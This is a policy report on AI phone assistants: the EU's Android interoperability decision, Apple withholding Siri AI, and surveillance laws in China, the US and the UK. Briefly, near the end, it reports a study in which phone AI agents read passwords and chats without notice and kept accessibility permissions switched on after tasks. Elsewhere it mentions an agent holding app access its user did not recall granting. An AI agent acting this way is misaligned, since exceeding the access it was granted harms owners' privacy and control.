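| One app's messages in notifications | Excluding Messages stops Siri from reading them out | No Gemini setting for a single app, but some apps can hide the text |

For someone who uses Signal and wants to keep the assistant for other things, the iPhone now has better controls than Android. On Android, that person must either rely on Signal to detect the assistant or turn on Screen security and lose the ability to take screenshots in Signal. The difference is smaller in languages other than English, because Gemini's automatic screen reading worked only in English as of late November.

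### Replies to the case for refusal

Some objections concern disabled users. Someone who can't see the screen may have more use than anyone for an assistant that can describe it, and a crude block can also interfere with screen readers. Whittaker answers that accessibility settings exist to help people use their apps, and that agents such as Muse are using them as a "skeleton key". That is a fair complaint about agents, but an app can't easily tell an agent from a screen reader when both use the same permission. The operating system is better placed to tell them apart. Apple's recent Mac update restricted the accessibility route and introduced permissions specifically for agents, according to Bot Mutiny.

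Another reply is that many people want the feature. A phone's owner can read their own messages, copy them or show them to a friend, so it seems odd to forbid the owner from asking software to find an address in them. I find this persuasive against a block that the user cannot lift, but less so against Signal's present design, which lets the user turn the protection off. It also doesn't account for the other people in the chat, who have not chosen the assistant.

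Usability is a stronger objection to Signal's present method than to its demands. Blocking every screenshot to stop assistants from reading the screen is clumsy, and Whittaker acknowledges this when she complains that the platforms make developers compromise "the core user experience". An opt-out that applied only to assistants would remove most of that inconvenience, though users would still lose the assistant's help in apps that opted out.

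The platform makers have said little about this in public. Apple did not immediately respond to Smalley's questions about Signal's announcement, and Google and Microsoft declined to comment. Whittaker says Google and Apple are talking to Signal about how their assistants should treat privacy-sensitive apps, and that she is "cautiously optimistic". As of early December, neither company appears to have announced the developer opt-out Signal wants.

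## The case for equal access by rival assistants

The European Commission, which enforces the EU's competition rules, wants other companies' assistants to have the same access as built-in ones, whereas Signal and EFF want to limit that access. About 60% of mobile users in the EU have Android devices. The Commission argues that competitors cannot win over those users while Gemini is almost the only assistant that can wake on a voice command, look across apps and act inside them.

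Privacy is also part of the argument. People who want an assistant with deep access to an Android phone, but don't want Google to run it, have little choice today unless the phone's manufacturer has a deal with another company, as Samsung has with Perplexity. The Commission says people should be able to choose assistants "that offer improved privacy and security", but doesn't name any. It also wants rivals to be able to run their own AI models on the phone, which would keep more data off servers. Well-known rivals such as ChatGPT and Muse do most of their work in the cloud, so the benefit depends on someone building a more private assistant and on people choosing it.

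Scott Morton (2026), an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, makes the economic case in more detail in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*. Most people carry one phone, she argues, so a company whose assistant works badly on that phone has no other way to reach them. Assistants also improve by learning from use, so a company that loses users early may fall further behind. She compares this with search, where a US court found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly, partly by paying Apple about 36% of search revenue to be the default on Apple's devices. By then, regulators had spent more than a decade on Google's conduct in search, largely without success, and she wants them to act earlier on assistants.

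Android gives Gemini more access than rival assistants today, but the claim that this will shut rivals out of the market is a prediction. Google points out that tens of millions of people a day already use ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity on Android as ordinary apps. Scott Morton concedes that AI assistants arguably face more competition now than search engines did when Google signed its first exclusive contracts, but she thinks AI develops so fast that the market could tip in Google's favour very soon. She also argues that a rival installed as an ordinary app is unlikely to succeed because it cannot do the most useful things people expect of an assistant. Her argument seems plausible, but nobody has yet measured how many people choose Gemini because of its access.

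### What Article 6(7) requires

The Commission is relying on the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 EU law that puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms other businesses need to reach customers. Under Article 6(7), a gatekeeper must give other companies free, "effective interoperability" with the operating system features that its own services use, so that a rival's product can work with the phone as well as the gatekeeper's own product does. The gatekeeper may still take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to protect the system's integrity, if it can justify them.

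The rule requires equal access but sets no minimum level of access. Google has to let rivals receive a live stream of the screen only because its own services can, so it could also comply by removing the stream from all services, including its own. But Google is unlikely to weaken Gemini, so the rule will probably increase the number of companies with deep access.

Because Article 6(7) is so general, the Commission can open "specification proceedings" and then has six months to specify what a particular gatekeeper must do. It opened them for Android in January 2026, published draft measures in April and adopted the final decision on 16 July. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that the measures bind Google, but the proceedings do not determine whether it has broken the law and cannot lead to a fine. A gatekeeper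 that fails to comply with the DMA can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, or 20% for repeated infringements, according to the European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*.

### The eleven features

The decision covers eleven Android features in four groups. Google may require an assistant to meet privacy, security and integrity conditions before it can use five of these features.

| Group | Feature | What a rival's assistant would get | Can Google set eligibility conditions? |
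|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button or navigation handle | The owner can call it up over any app, and it receives data about what is on the screen | No |
| Invocation | Always-on wake word | It answers to its own name, even with the display off | No |
| Context | Central access to app data | It can search what apps have put in Android's central store | Yes |
| Context | Context-aware intelligence | It can offer suggestions unprompted, as Magic Cue does | Yes |
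| Context | Ambient data | A live stream from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Actions | Structured app actions | It can carry out tasks that apps offer, including Gmail, Calendar and Maps | Yes |
| Actions | Screen automation | It can operate apps in a separate virtual window | Yes |
| Actions | System integration | It can change settings such as brightness and Bluetooth | Yes |
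| Resources | Google's on-device models | It can use models already on the phone, such as Gemini Nano, with equal performance | No |
| Resources | Its own on-device models | It can run them on the same terms as Google's | No |
| Resources | Background execution | It can keep working while the owner does something else | No |

Google must offer all this on other manufacturers' Android phones as well as its own. It must not make the settings needlessly cumbersome or require the owner to choose the rival as the default assistant. That last condition matters because Android currently gives central access to app data only to the default assistant, and there can be only one at a time. When Google adds a function to any of the eleven features, it must give rivals that function at the same time as Gemini.

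App developers keep some control, because the central store and the structured actions include only what both the developer and the phone's owner have chosen to share with assistants. Signal shares no data or actions with Gemini, so it would not have to share any with other assistants. But for screen automation and ambient data, the Commission mentions only the owner's consent. Signal would therefore have to block more assistants from its screen, and the app-level opt-out it wants from Google would have to apply to all of them.

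Oddly, the split between restricted and unrestricted features lets Google vet an assistant before it can dim the display, but not before it can receive live sound, video and screen contents. The Commission's public summary does not explain why. The Commission may have reasoned that Android apps can already use the microphone and camera with the owner's permission. But a continuous stream reveals more than the occasional recordings most apps make, especially when the assistant also has the right to run in the background.

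### How an assistant would qualify

Google must publish draft certification terms by 1 February 2027, for the Commission and other companies to comment on, and final terms by 1 May. From that day it must accept applications and assess each one within four weeks. The features are due in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest, but Google has until Android 19, and no later than 1 August 2028, to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once.

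Independent certifiers, as well as Google, will be able to approve assistants. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the measures, gives examples of the conditions for approval. An assistant must have "advanced reasoning capabilities" and be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", meaning the risks of software that acts by itself. Its developer must also keep up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI systems. The reasoning requirement seems to test whether a product is an AI assistant, while the others concern safety. None of these conditions has a measurable threshold, so much will depend on the terms Google drafts.

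Certification is the biggest change from the April draft. Apple (2026) complained in its May consultation response that the draft left user consent as the system's only protection and gave Google no way to exclude a company it knew to be misbehaving. Scott Morton read the same draft as letting Google set eligibility criteria. The final measures settle that disagreement for the five restricted features. Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if Google has a "consistent body of evidence" of practices that could cause serious and immediate harm.

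Google also gained time on many of the features, which the draft had required by 1 January 2027. The list of features changed less than it appears from the counts. Wolters Kluwer says twelve of the thirteen features remain, while the Commission counts eleven. The Commission no longer lists "proactive suggestions" as a separate feature but describes them under context-aware intelligence, and it now includes access to Google's own apps under structured actions.

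Two less prominent changes make Google's compliance harder to check. The draft would have required Google to supply publishable versions of all its progress reports, including monthly ones. The final text requires this only for the final report on each feature, unless the Commission asks for the others. The Commission also replaced some requirements to provide a documented programming interface with requirements to achieve a result. For example, the April draft would have required Google to create or open an interface through which rivals could register a wake word, while the final text requires Google to give them "the ability" to register one. An outside developer can test a published interface directly, but proving that a rival's wake word works as well as "Hey Google" requires comparing the two in use.

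Wolters Kluwer also finds the certification scheme hard to reconcile with the Commission's March 2025 decision on Apple, which concerned watches, headphones and other connected devices. In that decision, the Commission said a gatekeeper could not decide for itself which companies benefit from Article 6(7). Wolters Kluwer thinks the most likely explanation is that the Commission now considers AI agents riskier than headphones. If so, the Commission has already accepted part of the platform makers' argument.

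### Google's objections, set against the text

*Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (Kleidermacher and Liderman, 2026) set out Google's response on 5 August. Kleidermacher and Liderman, who both work on Android security at Google, welcomed "positive progress" since the draft but said the final measures still contained loopholes.

They first warn that the measures would give any unvetted app "continuous, hidden background access to microphones and screens", which is what the makers of malicious software want. They are right that the certification scheme doesn't cover ambient data. The word "hidden" is harder to justify, because the Commission says rivals get this data under the same conditions for "user consent and awareness" as Google. A rival could therefore listen or watch unnoticed only where Google's own services can. Google could show a clear signal whenever any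 assistant is using this data, and then require rivals to show it too. It would have to accept the same signal for its own features, such as Magic Cue, for which it has described no such signal.

Google also objects that users could bypass certification. According to Kleidermacher and Liderman, the Commission requires Google to let users grant screen automation even to an uncertified app. The Commission does not mention this in its public explanation, but the claim is probably accurate, because it is specific and anyone could check it against the published measures. A fraudster could talk a frightened victim through the bypass over the phone, much as fraudsters already persuade people to install remote-control software. This is a serious weakness in a scheme meant to keep unsafe assistants out, but it adds less danger than it first appears to, because Android owners can already give a downloaded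 app similar powers through the accessibility service.

The complaint about outside certifiers is the weakest of the three. Kleidermacher and Liderman say an app could gain restricted features through a certifier "without any oversight by Google or device manufacturers". They want Google to keep the final say over approving, suspending and revoking each assistant. By Wolters Kluwer's reading, though, Google approves the certifiers, can revoke a certification and appoints the body that hears appeals, in addition to its power to suspend. Google therefore has some oversight, even if it may not get to review every application. Wolters Kluwer worries that Google has too much control over its competitors.

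Much of the rest of Google's case is a forecast. In its post, Google cites figures on fraud, including $442 billion lost to scams in a year, though it also puts annual losses at roughly 1% of world GDP, which would be more than twice as much. These figures show that phone fraud is common, but not how much more of it there would be if rival assistants had Gemini's access. Google also warns of prompt injection, but Gemini faces that danger too. Google's better argument is that it has more reason than an unknown developer to prevent such attacks, and the means to respond when they happen.

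Twelve people from outside Google signed the post. Several work for companies that test or certify products, including DEKRA, Applus+ Laboratories, SGS, NCC Group and TrustCB. They know the subject, but their employers could also earn money from a demanding certification scheme, whether Google or the Commission designed it. Other signatories run security firms or work in policy and lobbying. The post lists their job titles but not whether Google is a customer of any of their employers. The signatories endorsed a fairly modest request that the Commission consult security experts more closely. In the post's harshest quotation, David Rogers of the security company Copper Horse calls the measures "dangerous for the security of every citizen of this world", but he was describing the April draft, which did not yet have the certification scheme.

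Apple makes a stronger version of the security argument in its consultation response, where it doubts that people can understand "persistent, system-wide, and interacting permissions" held by several assistants at once. The Muse case supports this, since a Meta employee did not recall giving her agent access to other apps. The Commission has reason to limit extra warnings, because platform makers have used them to put people off competitors' products. But the owner's consent is the main protection left for ambient data, and the evidence that it works is poor.

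### Why Siri AI is missing from European iPhones

Article 6(7) also binds Apple, because the Commission has designated iOS too, although the decision on Google does not apply to Apple. On 8 June 2026, Apple announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* that Siri AI would not come to iPhones or iPads in the EU with that year's releases. It is also unavailable on the Apple Watch there, since the watch needs a paired iPhone with Siri AI. Europeans can use it on Macs and the Vision Pro headset. Lefebvre (2026) explains in *Siri AI en Europe* that the gatekeeper rules do not apply to those devices.

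Apple said regulators would force it to give any AI system "nearly unlimited access" to a device as soon as Siri AI launched, including the ability to read and send messages, make purchases and open files. Apple's description is closer to the April draft for Android than to the final decision, which lets Google require certification for most of those abilities. But Apple was writing five weeks before that decision, and it could also base its prediction on the 2025 ruling on connected devices, in which the Commission had refused it this kind of discretion.

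Apple's alternative was a Trusted System Agent, its own software that would stand between other companies' assistants and the phone. Suppose an owner asks a rival assistant to tell a friend when the owner's flight lands. With direct access, the assistant would search the owner's mail for the booking and write the message. Under Apple's proposal, it would presumably pass the request to the agent, which would look up the flight and send the message itself, so the rival might never see the owner's mail. In its consultation response, Apple described such an agent as a way to check each action against what the user had asked for.

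This design is attractive for privacy because fewer companies would handle the owner's data. Its effect on competition depends on whether Siri AI would have to work through the same agent. Apple's statement does not address this, though it said rivals would get "the same features and capabilities" as Siri AI. Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026) reported that the proposal would limit the data assistants could access. If Siri AI could read everything and a rival could read only what Apple's agent passed on, the rival would give worse answers however good its model was.

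Apple also proposed to launch Siri AI first and introduce the new system gradually over 18 months. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, called this a request for an 18-month exemption and said it was "not an option", according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). He said that nothing in the DMA stops Apple from launching products, so the decision to withhold Siri AI was "Apple's and Apple's only". The two sides are probably describing the same plan, because during a gradual rollout Siri AI would have had abilities that its rivals lacked, which is what Article 6(7) forbids.

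Even so, the Commission has been more patient with Google than with Apple. Android has had to comply with Article 6(7) since March 2024, yet the July decision gave Google a little over a year to open most of the features and more than two years for concurrent wake words. Gemini can apparently keep its advantages in the meantime. The Commission could answer that Google's features were already on the market, whereas Apple wanted permission to create a new inequality. The legal difference is real, but it matters less to a company trying to compete with Gemini this year.

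The Commission has also said little about what was wrong with the Trusted System Agent. It told Neowin that Apple "did not develop proposals for DMA compliant interoperability solutions" (*EU Commission explains why Siri AI isn't launching in the EU*, 2026). Regnier said that Apple had been unable to meet the EU's standards on privacy and security, Il Sole 24 Ore reported. Without seeing the proposals, outsiders cannot tell whether Apple offered too little access or the Commission rejected a workable safeguard.

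Scott Morton rejects Apple's privacy objection entirely. She argues that users are asking for an assistant that reads their mail, that Apple has already let Google's AI onto the iPhone, and that Apple could set standards for other companies. The last point is good, and the Android decision now provides a working model for it. The first two are weaker, because an owner who trusts Apple with their mail hasn't agreed to trust every developer, and using a model built from Gemini does not necessarily give Google the data that passes through it. She also wants the Commission to examine the partnership between Apple and Google, because if Gemini's technology has privileged access to both iOS and Android, rivals could lose both ways of reaching phone users.

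Critics and supporters also disagree about how the rules would affect incentives to innovate. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank in Washington, argued that the April draft would discourage innovation on Android and turn Google into something like a public utility. Apple calls the draft measures an invitation to "free-riding". Scott Morton predicts that start-ups would instead move to Europe because they could be sure of reaching users there. The only evidence so far is that Europeans have gone without Siri AI on the iPhone, a loss that results from the dispute, whoever is to blame. Any new assistants that the rules encourage have yet to appear.

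Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, discussed the matter by video with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, on 30 June. Stanciuc (2026) reported no launch date in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks*, and Lefebvre found there was still none in mid-August. Siri AI remained unavailable on EU iPhones in November.

### Google's appeal

Google confirmed on 29 September that it had appealed to the EU's General Court in Luxembourg against the July decision and a separate order to share search data with competitors. Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* gives Google's grounds as weakened privacy safeguards and security risks to European users. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) adds that Google considers Android open enough already. The "irreversible harm" in that headline concerns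 the search order. According to Sood's *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* (2026), a Google executive was warning that competitors might see people's searches about their health or relationships.

An appeal does not by itself suspend a Commission decision, and as of early December the court does not appear to have ruled or changed any of the deadlines. Google therefore still has to publish its draft certification terms by 1 February. Those terms should show how strict it intends to be with assistants that compete with its own.

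## The case that the vendor's country decides the risk

Security agencies in several countries think the most important fact about an assistant is which government can give its vendor orders. An owner can switch a feature off and a regulator can demand certification, but neither measure helps much if a government can secretly force the vendor to hand over data or change its software. The vendor's jurisdiction is the set of countries whose laws allow this.

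NÚKIB, the Czech Republic's cyber security agency, gives the fullest public statement of this view in its *Warning* of 3 September 2025. It argues that most states cannot regularly check whether technology products are secure, especially when the manufacturer can manage them remotely to deliver updates. Inspecting the device is therefore not enough, and buyers must also consider whether they trust the manufacturer and the legal and political system it operates under.

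A built-in assistant strengthens this argument because it can already search people's messages, so a state no longer needs the vendor to write a tool for that. The assistant would only have to be given a different instruction and a place to send the answer.

### What the laws can demand

The National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn of it (Article 7). Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies require that help. Their officers may also consult an organisation's files, requisition its communications equipment and premises, and set up their own equipment there. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime. The agencies must respect human rights,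 and people may report abuses, but the law does not require a judge to approve a request.

Lawyers disagree about how far Article 7 goes. In *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, Tanner (2017) described the obligations as "ill-defined and open-ended". Jeremy Daum, who translates and analyses Chinese law, argued in 2024 that the article may never have been meant to make companies gather information, and that the law punishes only obstruction. But he accepted that a company would struggle to resist a direct request, which is what matters to a phone owner. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, published by Canada's intelligence service, adds that the law partly codified existing practice. If so, companies would still face pressure to cooperate even under a narrower reading of the text.

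The law's reach abroad is also uncertain. In 2018, Huawei submitted a Chinese law firm's opinion that the law did not cover Huawei's subsidiaries and staff outside China. The Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling concluded in 2019 that the law could apply to such subsidiaries, though the firm worked from an English translation. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, notes that several related security laws apply outside China. The question may not matter much for phones, because the parent company in China usually writes the software.

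China's laws also apply to foreign companies that operate there. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023) warned that these laws give the Chinese government more grounds to access data held by American firms in China, and may compel those firms' Chinese employees to help its intelligence services. Apple stores mainland customers' iCloud data with a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government, so an iPhone owner in Shanghai has to consider both the US and Chinese governments.

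The US CLOUD Act of 2018 is narrower. With a warrant or other legal order, American authorities can make a communications or cloud company produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the servers are. The Act covers any such company under US jurisdiction, which can include a foreign firm that does business in the US. Investigators usually need a judge's approval in each case to get the content of messages. The Act does not require a company to decrypt data it cannot read.

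Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is broader and serves intelligence agencies. It lets the US government collect the communications of foreigners outside the country without a warrant for each person. A special court approves the general rules once a year, and officials then choose the targets. Companies must secretly supply the "information, facilities, or assistance" needed for the collection, although they can challenge an order in that court. In April 2024 Congress passed a version covering a wider range of companies and due to expire in April 2026. If the law lapses, collection that the court has already approved can continue for up to a year.

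Of these powers, Britain's technical capability notices come closest to an order to change a product. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can require a telecommunications operator, including one abroad, to build or keep the ability to carry out warrants. That can include removing encryption the operator applied, where practicable. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the operator may not reveal it without permission. The authorities still need a separate warrant to access anyone's data.

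| Power | Who must comply | What the state can demand | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's National Intelligence Law | Any organisation or citizen | Support and cooperation, access to files, use of equipment | No judge required |
| US CLOUD Act | Communications and cloud companies under US jurisdiction | Data they hold or control in any country | Usually a judge in each case, for content |
| US Section 702 | Communications providers and some companies with access to their equipment | Communications of foreigners abroad, and help collecting them | A court approves yearly rules, and officials pick targets |
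| UK technical capability notice | Telecommunications operators, including some abroad | The ability to carry out warrants, including removing their own encryption | A minister and a judicial commissioner |

Chinese regulations from 2021 are less well known than Article 7 but may matter as much for phones. According to NÚKIB, they require manufacturers to report security flaws to the industry ministry within two days. The ministry passes the reports to the Ministry of State Security, and manufacturers may not tell foreign organisations about the flaws. Just by following the reporting rule, a vendor could let Chinese intelligence learn how to break into a phone before its owner gets the fix.

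### The Czech warning and DeepSeek

The Czech warning covers sending system or user data to China and managing equipment remotely from there. It also applies to Hong Kong and Macau, and to companies based in any of these places, so a Chinese firm that rents a server in Frankfurt is still covered. NÚKIB rated the threat "High", meaning likely to very likely.

Organisations regulated by the Czech Cyber Security Act, such as operators of essential systems, must use that rating in their own risk assessments, but the warning is not a ban and they decide what to do. NÚKIB advises politicians, senior officials and other likely targets of foreign spies to consider restricting or giving up such products. It asks the general public only to pay more attention to what a product can access and where it sends data. It also passes on the Czech domestic intelligence service's advice to take particular care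 with smartphones, because they can collect location, conversations, sound and video.

The reasoning is partly legal and partly based on China's conduct. The Czech government has attributed a hacking campaign against its foreign ministry, dating from 2022, to APT31, a group linked to China's Ministry of State Security. The campaign is good evidence that Chinese intelligence wants Czech data, but weaker evidence about phone makers, because hacking a network does not require a vendor's help. NÚKIB gives no example of a phone maker handing over an owner's data, but it also relied on classified information, which may contain one.

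Authorities in several countries had already acted against the assistant made by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as unlawful because the company had not shown that Germans' data would be adequately protected in China. NÚKIB also cites measures by the Netherlands and Australia. In the Czech Republic, the agency issued a separate warning about DeepSeek and the government banned the company's products from state administration, according to a quarterly review by NÚKIB (2025).

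These measures targeted DeepSeek's own products and services, but in February 2025 Chinese manufacturers including Huawei, Honor and Oppo also began adding its R1 model to their phone assistants for customers in China. DeepSeek publishes the model for others to run, so a manufacturer can operate it on its own servers without sending DeepSeek any data. Blocking the DeepSeek app would not affect such an assistant. DeepSeek would also matter less to the risk than the manufacturer, which runs the servers and controls the updates.

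Chinese phones sold in Europe usually come with Google's Gemini rather than a Chinese assistant. The owner of a Xiaomi phone in Prague may therefore have an operating system modified by a Chinese company and an assistant run by an American one. The Chinese and American governments both have some power over that phone, so it makes little sense to treat it as belonging to a single country.

Governments have done less about the handsets. Since late 2022 the United States has refused to authorise new equipment from Huawei and from ZTE, which made the first Doubao phone. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed powers to restrict suppliers from countries it considers a security concern, but only in critical sectors, not for consumers' phones. No European government appears to have banned Chinese phones or their assistants for the general public in 2026.

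### Lithuania's test of three Chinese phones

The best-documented dispute about Chinese phones began before they had today's kind of AI assistant. Lithuania's National Cyber Security Centre examined the software on a Huawei P40, a Xiaomi Mi 10T and a OnePlus 8T and decoded some of the phones' traffic. Its report, *Assessment of cybersecurity of mobile devices supporting 5G technology sold in Lithuania* (2021), describes four risks in detail, three on the Xiaomi phone and one on the Huawei. Lithuania's Ministry of National Defence said the investigators found no vulnerabilities in the OnePlus.

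The problem with Huawei was its app store, which sent people to outside stores when it lacked the app they wanted. Some apps in those outside stores were fakes or carried viruses. This danger has little to do with the Chinese state, and the three best-known outside stores operated in the United States, Ireland and the Netherlands.

Two of the Xiaomi findings concerned data sent by the phone's browser. It sent Xiaomi's servers in Singapore up to 61 kinds of information about settings and use, such as the phone's language and whether the owner synchronised bookmarks. It also sent more revealing data, including web addresses and search terms, through Google Analytics to Google's servers in the United States, where Xiaomi could use it.

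The centre's other data finding was that when an owner signed up for Xiaomi's cloud service, the phone sent an encrypted text to register the number and then deleted it from the log. The centre warned that this mechanism could send data without the user's knowledge. But according to the centre's own step-by-step account, the phone first notified the owner that it would send a text and requested permission, although the owner could not see the message or the number it went to.

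The finding that made headlines was a list of political terms on the Xiaomi phone. Seven preinstalled apps, including the browser, the music player and a security app, downloaded a file called MiAdBlacklistConfig from a server in Singapore and kept it up to date. Its 449 entries in Chinese included "Free Tibet", "The Voice of America" and "Long live Taiwan's independence", as well as al-Qaida's North African branch. The centre concluded that the phone could search incoming content for these terms and hide whatever matched.

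The code printed in the assessment searches the title and text of each advertisement for terms on the list and blocks the advertisement if it finds one. Nothing in that excerpt checks web pages or private messages. The browser on the Lithuanian phone downloaded the list but did not apply it, even to advertisements. The centre said Xiaomi had deactivated the function in the European Union, but the log the centre printed shows only that personalised advertising was off there, which may or may not be the same setting.

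The Lithuanian ministry was more worried about what Xiaomi could do next. It said the company could turn the filter on remotely at any time, without the owner's permission, and might add terms in the Latin alphabet. Margiris Abukevičius, the deputy defence minister, advised people not to buy Chinese phones and to get rid of those they had as fast as possible, according to The Independent's *Xiaomi phones seem to have a built-in 'censorship' blacklist*. He made no exception for OnePlus, though the investigators had found nothing wrong with it, so his advice follows only if the vendor's country matters more than the test results.

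Politics may have influenced how strongly the ministry spoke. DW's *Lithuania raises alarm on Chinese-made phones* noted that relations between Lithuania and China were strained. China had recalled its ambassador in August 2021 because Lithuania was letting Taiwan open an office under its own name. The dispute doesn't make the technical findings wrong, and the centre published enough code for others to check them.

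### Xiaomi's answer and the later tests

Xiaomi said the file belonged to advertising software that protected users from pornography, violence, hate speech and other offensive material, LRT (2021) reported. It denied ever restricting its users' searches, calls, browsing or messages, and said it would hire an outside expert to assess the claims. The defence ministry replied that Xiaomi was admitting its phones could filter content, according to Newshub's *Xiaomi engages expert to assess Lithuania's allegations on smartphone censorship* (2021).

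The technology site XDA Developers examined the software and found evidence for Xiaomi's explanation. The Independent reports that XDA counted 2,210 entries, which mentioned rival smartphones as well as Tibet and Hong Kong. A company might well want to keep all of these subjects out of its advertisements. But "Free Tibet" is hardly offensive in the way pornography is, and a company that screens it out of advertising has applied Chinese political limits to its product, regardless of who asked for them.

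Taiwan's telecommunications regulator then had the same Xiaomi model tested in October 2021. The Taipei Times (2022) reported that the regulator found the list in seven built-in apps and said the program could stop the phone from opening related websites. Taiwan News reported that the list had over 2,000 terms and that the apps could send browsing history to servers in Beijing. Xiaomi denied this too, according to Bloomberg Law's *Xiaomi Denies Taiwan Allegation it Could Send User Data to China* (2022). The claim about websites goes well beyond the code that Lithuania printed, but it could still be true, since the filter was switched off for the EU and presumably not for phones sold in Taiwan.

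Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) reached the most reassuring result. It began a technical examination in September 2021 and spent months on several Xiaomi devices, according to Android Central's *German cybersecurity watchdog says it found no evidence of censorship*. In January 2022 the BSI said it had found no anomalies that required further investigation or other measures, according to Table.Media's *Accusations against Xiaomi* (2022). In *Germany's security watchdog finds no evidence of censorship on Xiaomi phones*, XDA Developers took the finding as support for its own analysis.

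The German and Lithuanian results can both be right. The BSI looked for anomalies that called for action, and an advertising filter that did nothing in Europe might not count as one. The Lithuanians objected to Xiaomi's ability to turn it on. The BSI replied briefly to journalists and does not appear to have published its methods, so outsiders can check its work less easily than Lithuania's. The evidence indicates that Xiaomi's apps could block advertisements containing political terms and that the company could change the list of terms remotely, but nobody showed that it had censored a European's browsing or messages.

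Nobody appears to have published a similar test on recent AI handsets. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) describes the closest study, in which the Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute, an affiliate of a Chinese media group, examined six smartphones running AI agents. The agents used accessibility permissions to read everything on the screen, including bank passwords and chats, without notifying the owner. Some phones turned the permission off after the task, while others left it on after ordering a taxi. The study shows how much these agents could read, but it did not test for political filters or whether a government could obtain the data.

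Regular testing is possible. The *2020 Smartphone System Embedded Software Cyber Security Sampling Inspection* from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs covered models including ten that had sold well that year. But an AI handset would be harder to examine for censorship, because a language model can recognise a political subject without a list of forbidden words. It may also do so on a server that investigators cannot inspect, so they might find nothing as easy to read as MiAdBlacklistConfig.

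### European concern about American vendors

Europeans have made much the same argument about the United States. On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs. A senator asked whether he could guarantee, under oath, that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without France's agreement. Carniaux said he could not, but that it had never happened. Microsoft also said it resists demands it considers unfounded and tries to redirect them to the customer.

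His answer concerned Microsoft's cloud services, not Copilot or Recall. It would also apply to anything Copilot stores on Microsoft's servers, because the CLOUD Act makes no exception for AI. But Microsoft does not ordinarily have a copy of Recall's pictures to hand over, because Recall stores them on the owner's computer.

Section 702 has troubled European courts more than the CLOUD Act has. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the main agreement for sending personal data to the United States, partly because Section 702 gave Europeans too little protection from American surveillance. The two sides then negotiated a replacement that included a new body to review complaints. The EU's General Court upheld the new agreement on 3 September 2025.

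A state can also make a vendor withdraw a service. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Karim Khan, the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, had lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had not stopped providing services to the court. The episode still made European officials worry that a dispute with Washington could affect the software they use.

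NÚKIB recommends manufacturers from countries with the same or a similar political, legal or business environment, especially for critical infrastructure. Most American vendors would pass that test. It is reasonable for a Czech agency, whose country depends on the United States as an ally, but less useful to a French hospital or an official at the International Criminal Court. American courts restrain American agencies, but Section 702 applies specifically to foreigners abroad, who get weaker protection from it than Americans do.

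### Legal power, capability and use

Separating legal power, technical capability and evidence of use makes it easier to judge the argument that the vendor's country decides the risk. China has broader legal power than Britain or the United States, and weaker independent checks on it. The British and American powers are more specific but still include secret orders, and Britain can require a company to weaken its own product.

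Vendors' technical capabilities differ much less by country. Xiaomi's filter attracted attention because investigators found that it could be switched on remotely, but any company that delivers security updates, American or Chinese, could install something similar.

The best-documented cases of states compelling vendors are American and British, which the security agencies' argument does not predict. The US government reported roughly 290,000 Section 702 targets in 2024. In 2016 it obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software that would help the FBI get into a locked iPhone, then dropped the case when it found another way in. In early 2025, according to press reports, Britain ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted iCloud backups. Apple withdrew the strongest form of that encryption from British customers instead of building a way around it.

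No public case seems to show a Chinese phone maker giving a European owner's data to Chinese intelligence, but that doesn't mean China obtains such data less often than the United States does. Chinese law requires secrecy and Chinese companies have little opportunity to object in public, whereas the United States publishes surveillance statistics and Apple could fight its order in open court. American secrecy can also last for years. In December 2023, after Senator Ron Wyden revealed that governments were demanding records of phone notifications from Apple and Google, Apple said the US government had prohibited it from disclosing these demands.

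An owner can therefore tell from the vendor's country which state has the easiest route to the data, but not how likely that state is to use it. A Taiwanese official or a Uyghur exile has good reason to avoid a Chinese assistant even if no such use has been documented. For a British campaigner worried about the British police, a Chinese phone's vendor might be harder for the police to get data from, but that would be a poor reason to buy the phone if its security were worse.

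### Local servers and on-device processing

Vendors often respond to these worries by promising to store data in the customer's region. This helps with local privacy law but does little to stop a government from forcing the vendor to hand over data. The CLOUD Act applies wherever a company keeps the data, and Xiaomi remained under China's jurisdiction even with servers in Singapore. Customers would be better protected if an independent local company ran the servers, or if they held encryption keys that the vendor could not obtain.

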